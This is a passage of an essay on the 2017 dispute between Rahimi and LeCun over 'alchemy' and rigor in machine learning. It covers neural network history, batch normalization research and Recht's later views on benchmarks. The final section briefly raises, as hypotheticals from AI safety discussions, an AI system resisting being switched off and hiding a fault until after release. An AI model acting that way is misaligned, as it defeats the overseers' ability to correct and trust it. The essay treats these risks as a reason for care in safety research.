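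Vapnik belonged to Jackel's group too, so this was partly an argument between colleagues. The SVM, LeCun's prime example of a method with good theory, also owed something to tinkering. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that almost everyone in the group was working on neural networks when she, Vapnik and Bernhard Boser developed it. Boser spent his last three months before moving to Berkeley programming an algorithm that Vapnik had invented in the 1960s. Guyon suggested adding the kernel. Vapnik resisted because a rival team at his old institute had come up with that idea, but Boser tried it anyway and it worked.

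Neural networks were also hard for outsiders to use. LeCun and Léon Bottou had to write their own simulator, including an interpreter for the programming language Lisp. The 2007 slides include the complaint that "Only Yann can do it" and a weak rebuttal, the single example of Mike O'Neill, a programmer who had posted his own version online.

Bad luck also played a part. When AT&T broke itself up in 1996, LeCun's group lost the engineers who turned its research into products. The patents on convolutional networks went to another company, NCR, and LeCun told Mitchell that nobody there knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun was the field's most persistent advocate of convolutional networks, but partly because of the breakup, he spent about five years of the lost decade on image compression. He returned to neural networks in 2002.

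A lack of understanding also held neural networks back, which lends support to Rahimi's argument. Hinton said that researchers had usually started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the gradient shrank as it passed back through the layers. If each layer halves the gradient, only about a thousandth is left after ten layers. For years Hinton, LeCun and Bengio believed that deep networks needed a separate stage of training without labels. LeCun told Mitchell that a different nonlinear function, proper normalization and "a few tricks" turned out to be enough. Simple experiments on how gradients shrink, of the kind Rahimi was asking for, might have brought the revival sooner.

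The way the neglect ended also fits poorly with LeCun's explanation. A convolutional network won the ImageNet image recognition competition in 2012, and within two years computer vision had switched to neural networks. In speech recognition, nearly every mobile system used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Nobody had found a convergence guarantee in the meantime, so if the lack of one had been the main obstacle, it should have continued to hold neural networks back.

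Some of the resistance had little to do with theory. Shortly before the ImageNet result, LeCun submitted a paper to a leading computer vision conference on a network that labelled every pixel in an image. He says it matched the best results and ran fifty times faster than its closest competitor. All three reviewers rejected it. He told Mitchell that most of them had never heard of convolutional networks and did not believe an unknown method could work so well, and that one asked why he wanted to learn features he could design by hand. In the same interview he still blamed unsatisfactory theory for the neglect, but he also said that much of scientific change is social and that "no one is to blame for it".

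On balance, LeCun was right that researchers used the lack of guarantees as a reason to ignore neural networks, and that convolutional networks deserved more attention. But he probably overstated the harm. Even enthusiastic researchers would have struggled to get the results of 2012 with the computers and datasets of 1998. The demand for theory may have delayed the revival by a few years, but probably not by ten.

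### The streetlight and the record score

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, responded to LeCun's lost car keys comparison in a blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed with LeCun where the goal is practical, and cited Jack Edmonds, who had warned in a founding paper on efficient algorithms that no rigid criterion should hold back the development of useful ones. But Barak argued that if the goal is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start with the simplest and best-lit part and then "shine new lights" further out.

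The linear networks that theorists can solve exactly are a good example, since nobody would use one to recognize images. Barak's defence works as long as researchers who study what theory can explain don't stop others from studying what it can't yet explain. LeCun complained that they did stop others in the 1990s, by rejecting their papers.

Ferenc Huszár wrote that neural networks had once suffered for their lack of theoretical guarantees, and that reviewers were now just as unfairly dismissing any idea that did not come close to the best score on a benchmark. He gave the example of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from fake ones. The original paper was hugely influential, but he thought it would be "unpublishable" in 2017 because its images no longer looked good enough. He had also seen a reviewer judge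 a paper's novelty by whether its method was the most efficient.

Huszár called rejecting ideas for low scores at least as wrong as rejecting them for lack of theory, and added that Rahimi had not suggested the latter. Judging strictly by scores would not have protected neural networks in the 1990s either, since plain networks did slightly worse than SVMs on handwritten digits.

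## How Rahimi and others responded, and where the disagreement lay

### The exchange on Facebook

LeCun had told Rahimi to fix the theory himself and cited his own workshops with mathematicians as an example. Rahimi replied that Moritz Hardt, another machine learning researcher, had given him the same advice a year earlier, but that progress had been hard with only a small group and he was "overwhelmed by the scale of the task". He said the speech "was a plea for others to help".

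Rahimi also conceded that alchemical approaches are important because they speed researchers up and fix immediate problems. He had the deepest respect for people who could build working systems on quickly formed intuitions, including LeCun. He thought LeCun had probably developed this skill by running more experiments than almost anyone else. Newcomers lack that experience, so the work looks like magic to them. Rahimi wanted the experts to share "pedagogical nuggets", meaning experiments and theorems simple enough to teach.

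LeCun agreed with him about teaching. According to Synced, he added that simple, general theorems are good, but that there may never be simple ones specific to neural networks. He compared this to the lack of analytical solutions for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and for the three-body problem, which asks how three objects move under one another's gravity. Physicists know the equations in both cases but have no general formula for the solution, so they usually compute the motion step by step.

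The comparison supports Rahimi's case as much as LeCun's. In 1883 Osborne Reynolds, an engineer in Manchester, released a thread of dye into water flowing through a glass tube and watched for the point where the thread broke up. He found that the change from smooth to turbulent flow depends on one number: the water's speed times its density times the tube's width, divided by the water's viscosity. In ordinary pipes, turbulence begins when this number is somewhere above 2,000. Reynolds found it without a general solution of the equations of fluid flow, and engineers still rely on it.

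### What Rahimi and Recht said they had meant

Rahimi and Recht answered the wider response the following week in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. They wrote that by rigor they chiefly meant better experiments, "not more mathematical theories". Their model was the experimental physicist, who explains a puzzling effect by running controlled tests. They complained that in machine learning, empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". They wanted "more effort in justification, not less invention". They said they had used "alchemy" as a name for a method that produces practical results, "not as a pejorative".

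The speech mostly supports this. Near the end, Rahimi asked his listeners to compare the experiments they had run that year to improve a score with those they had run to explain something puzzling, and said the field needed more of the explanatory kind. LeCun missed this request when he took the complaint to be mainly about theory.

Rahimi had given LeCun reasons to take offence. He offered "alchemy" as a replacement for the popular slogan that machine learning was "the new electricity", so it was bound to sound like a demotion. He admitted that he and Recht had once set out to deflate deep learning. And the "rigor police" he missed were learning theorists from the years when the conference turned down LeCun's workshop. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this phrase had backfired. They had meant an inner voice, though the audience could not have guessed that. They had picked four theorists because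 they tested their own arguments by asking whether they would dare present them to one of those four.

### How other researchers reacted

The audience had applauded Rahimi's speech for about forty seconds. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, told Synced that LeCun had overreacted and that the two positions hardly conflicted. He took Rahimi to mean that deep learning lacks a clear explanation and needs one, and LeCun to mean that it can solve problems without one. Yuandong Tian, a research manager at Facebook, saw a familiar academic quarrel between first principles and empiricism, but that description does not fit well, because Rahimi was asking for a better kind of empiricism.

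In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, Ferenc Huszár wrote that LeCun had raised good points about engineering but had argued against things Rahimi did not say. He found Rahimi's talk provocative rather than insulting. He accepted methods with little or no theory behind them, but not loose evaluation.

His reason was that researchers try many versions of a new idea, adjust the settings by hand, and report the result that looks best. Suppose that 20 versions are all useless and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement through luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. So when LeCun pointed to methods that "empirically work better", the evidence for any particular method could be weaker than it seemed. This is less of a problem for LeCun's case for neural networks as a whole, because many researchers had used them successfully on many problems.

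*Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses Huszár's essay and LeCun's post. It lists seven kinds of evidence for a method, including mathematical theory, toy problems, benchmarks and commercial success, and argues that none is enough alone. For example, results on toy problems and benchmarks may not carry over to real applications, and paying customers can be fooled.

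In May 2018 the journal *Science* reported on the dispute in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018). The article distinguished the alchemy problem from researchers' failure to reproduce each other's results and from the difficulty of explaining how a system reached a particular conclusion. François Chollet of Google told Hutson that people choose learning rates, which set the size of each training step, by "folklore and magic spells". LeCun had not changed his mind. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. "Engineering is messy."

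### Where they agreed and where they did not

| Question | Rahimi and Recht | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Do the methods work? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the field need to understand them better? | Yes | Yes |
| May people use a method before anyone can explain it? | Yes, at least when little is at stake | Yes |
| Is it a fault to have no explanation yet? | Yes, if researchers settle for "because it worked" | No, this is normal in engineering |
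| Who should supply the explanations? | Everyone, especially the people who build the systems | Many researchers, including the critics |
| Do high stakes change the standard? | Yes | Not addressed in his post |

Some commentators framed the dispute as a choice between performance and understanding, which neither man had proposed. Synced ended its report by asking whether people want effective models without explanations or simpler, transparent models that work less well. Rahimi had not asked anyone to give up effective models, and LeCun had called understanding "a good thing".

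The two sides used partly different standards to judge whether unexplained success is a fault. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes operational rigor, which makes systems perform reliably, from epistemic rigor, which establishes why they behave as they do. Nguyen argues that modern deep learning has put operational rigor first. LeCun was defending the field's performance, while Rahimi was criticizing its explanations, so both could be right.

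LeCun and Rahimi disagreed about how to divide researchers' time. LeCun told Hutson that moving too much effort from new techniques to understanding could slow innovation and discourage people from using AI. Rahimi and Recht had said they did not want innovation to slow, but explaining old techniques takes time away from developing new ones, so their position works only if the explanations lead to enough progress to make up for it. Lipton and Steinhardt argue in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that this has happened before. Many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful empirical studies, such as comparisons of the nonlinear functions used between layers. They think looser habits often result from that success rather than cause it.

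LeCun's "fix it" is reasonable advice to a theorist, but it puts the work on people who may lack the builders' experience. Critics who do the work also need someone to listen. Huszár had found a theoretical flaw in scheduled sampling, which trains models to produce sequences by sometimes feeding them their own earlier outputs instead of the correct ones. Reviewers told him that the method worked on real problems, and others said it must be correct because it had won a competition. Huszár replied that it is still a problem if a method works for reasons other than those its inventors gave.

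LeCun did not mention health care or elections, the high-stakes areas Rahimi had raised, in his post, and Rahimi did not bring them up again in his reply. He and Recht returned to high stakes only at the end of the addendum, where they welcomed work on ethics, fairness, interpretability and safety.

When the stakes are higher, people need stronger evidence, but not always an explanation. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they work, relying instead on trials and close monitoring. An explanation of batch normalization also wouldn't tell a doctor why a system had flagged a particular patient. But testing can replace understanding only if the tests are strict, and Huszár complained that in machine learning they often weren't.

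### The work on rigor in 2018

Rahimi then tried to fix the field's experiments rather than its theory. He, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko wrote a short position paper, which Hutson reports they presented in Vancouver on 30 April 2018. They argued that empirical rigor had not kept up with the pace of results, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. In one of their examples, the designers of a leading translation system had not known which parts of it mattered. When researchers removed most of its complexity, it translated from English into German and French better and more efficiently.

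Rahimi proposed practical remedies, including ablation studies, in which researchers remove a system's parts one at a time to see what each contributes. He also suggested breaking results down by type of case, since a better average can hide worse performance on, say, long sentences.

A month later came an answer to the question Rahimi had asked on stage about batch normalization. For each unit in a layer, the technique takes the outputs y for a batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns:

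ŷ = (y − μ)/σ, z = γŷ + β

The accepted explanation for batch normalization was that it keeps the inputs to later layers stable. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained an image network with batch normalization, but added random noise after each normalization and changed the noise's mean and spread at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a plain network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normal batch-normalized one, and much better than the plain one. When they added the same noise to the plain network, it did not train at all.

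They also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update. If the accepted explanation were right, batch normalization would reduce this change, but it often increased it. The effect was strongest in a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, similar to the one in Rahimi's demonstration but deeper.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that the technique makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. For a unit's outputs over a batch of m examples, they proved that

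‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖∇L‖² − ⟨1, ∇L⟩²/m − ⟨∇L, ŷ⟩²/m),

where L is the loss without batch normalization and L̂ the loss with it. The two subtracted terms are the part of the gradient that would shift all the outputs equally and the part that would stretch them. Normalization cancels any shift or stretch, so those parts have no effect. What remains is usually a smaller gradient, and a loss that changes less abruptly.

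The experiments are stronger evidence against the old explanation than the theorem is for the new one. The theorem compares the two losses around a single layer at one moment in training, so it does not prove that smoothness causes the faster training. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against the old explanation but emphasizes a different benefit of batch normalization, which is that training can adjust the length and direction of the weights separately.

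Santurkar and colleagues cited the speech and thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. Their noise test was the kind of simple experiment Rahimi had wanted, and it showed that the field had spent three years repeating an explanation that was probably wrong. The result also supports LeCun's position, because batch normalization had worked throughout those years. Several other ways of normalizing worked about as well, so its inventors may have found a good method partly by luck.

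### Recht's later view of benchmarks

In 2018 Recht told Hutson that AI should borrow from physicists, who are good at reducing a problem to a toy version. He has since given much more credit to competition. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists his 2024 commentary, "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", among the responses to an essay by the statistician David Donoho. Frictionless reproducibility means that researchers share their data, can rerun each other's code and compete on the same tests.

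Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, calls this culture the main driver of progress in machine learning. He argues that classical statistics, by which he means significance tests, error bars and related guarantees about new data, has given the field poor advice. If researchers had followed it, "nothing would have ever gotten built". LeCun had said much the same about convergence guarantees. Recht (2026), in *Benchmarking Culture*, adds that the field advances "by demonstration alone", and that people use neural networks today because of the ImageNet competition.

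Recht has moved much closer to LeCun on what produces progress. In the addendum, he and Rahimi had complained about empiricism as "beating benchmarks", but Recht now thinks that beating them is how the field advances. He presents this as a description, not an ideal, and he still wants explanations. He complains that people would rather invent more statistical tests than find out why shared benchmarks work so well. He also doubts that leaderboards can determine the value of chatbots and coding agents, which people judge by using them.

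Recht has not changed his position on high-stakes cases. He quotes Gelman and says he strongly agrees that it is a mistake to restrict researchers in the hope of speeding up research, but that outsiders may tell them what to do "for safety or public policy reasons".

### The post in AI safety discussions

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss risks from AI, drew a distinction similar to Gelman's. The commenter was responding to a later argument between LeCun and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off. The commenter thought LeCun had disagreed with Rahimi about whether experiment or theory is the better way to make AI more capable, and with Russell about which is the better way to think about safety.

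The commenter was inclined to trust LeCun about capability, because he had been the more successful researcher, but allowed that theory might prove more useful in the long run. But being right about capability is not good evidence of being right about safety. The commenter feared that AI experts would assume their instincts also applied to safety, and would never study it long enough to find out otherwise.

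The two questions are worth keeping apart. Trial and error works when people notice their errors and can recover from them. When a network fails to train, the researcher loses some time and electricity and tries again. An AI system that causes serious harm, or hides a fault until after its release, may not allow a second attempt. This risk does not make theory the answer, because a theory that nobody can test may also be wrong, and safety researchers can experiment on systems that are still weak enough to control.

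Another LessWrong commenter cited LeCun's post approvingly as a warning to safety researchers against forcing reality to fit their existing models. The commenter suggested singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, as a modern example of theory built to fit deep learning. Someone replied that mathematicians had developed it independently of deep learning and that it covers learning systems in general. If so, singular learning theory, like Maxwell's equations, came before the engineering it may help to explain.
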